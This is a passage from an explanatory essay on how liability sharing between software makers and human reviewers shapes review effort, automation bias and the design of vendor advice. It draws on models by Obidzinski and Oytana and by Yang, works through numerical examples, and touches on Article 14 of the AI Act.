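| Doctor | sees 40% of errors | 35% | 0.35 | 20.0 |
| Half each | sees 40% of errors | 21% | 0.11 | 17.7 |
| Maker | sees 40% of errors | 5% | 0 | 16.6 |

The doctor works harder in the second row than in the first because the software is much worse, but the best effort at that error rate would be 0.87. In the last row, the doctor is a purely deferential reviewer, yet society is better off than in the second or third row because the maker pays for every real error and prevents most of them.

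Sharing liability doesn't always help. When the maker pays more, the doctor investigates less, and more accurate software reduces the doctor's effort further. If investigation prevented much more of the harm, the lost effort could outweigh the gain in accuracy. Obidzinski and Oytana give a condition under which sharing is better than making the user pay everything, but to apply it, a legislature would need to know how much users overrate a particular product and how that changes as the product improves.

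The model also gives reason to doubt Article 14's approach to automation bias. The Act relies on providers to enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, but Obidzinski and Oytana point out that a monopolist has no reason to correct customers who overrate its product.

### Advice designed to trigger a review

A vendor can also influence when reviewers check by choosing what to tell them. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a vendor whose software calculates a reliable score for each case. The vendor chooses what advice to send to a human decision maker, who then either rules at once or pays to open a review. The vendor and the decision maker share the losses from wrong decisions.

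Starting a review takes a fixed amount of effort, so the vendor designs the software's advice around the point at which the reviewer would start one. The software may then give the same message for very different cases. As a result, the reviewer and the software together can do worse than the better of the two alone, even if the reviewer is unbiased.

For example, suppose a wrong decision costs $100, which the vendor and a benefits office share equally. A review costs the office $5 and is always correct. Half of the claims have a 96 percent chance of being valid, and half have a 4 percent chance. If the software reports these figures, the official grants the first group, refuses the second and is wrong 4 percent of the time. A review would save the office only $2 on average, less than the $5 it costs, so the official reviews none of the claims.

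Suppose the software labels every claim "unclear". The official sees an even chance either way and reviews them all. This saves the vendor its $2 share of the expected loss on each claim, but the office spends $5 per claim to prevent a combined expected loss of $4.

Yang finds that shifting liability towards the decision maker reduces such distortions. In the example, if the office paid all the damages, the vendor would gain nothing from vague advice. With accurate scores, the official would still rule without a review, because the review would cost $5 and prevent only a $4 loss.

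In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, by contrast, shifting liability towards the maker can help. The results differ because their maker profits when a user trusts the software too much, while the vendor in this example profits from making the official doubtful enough to check. A legislature that applied the same liability rule to both products would probably make one of the problems worse.
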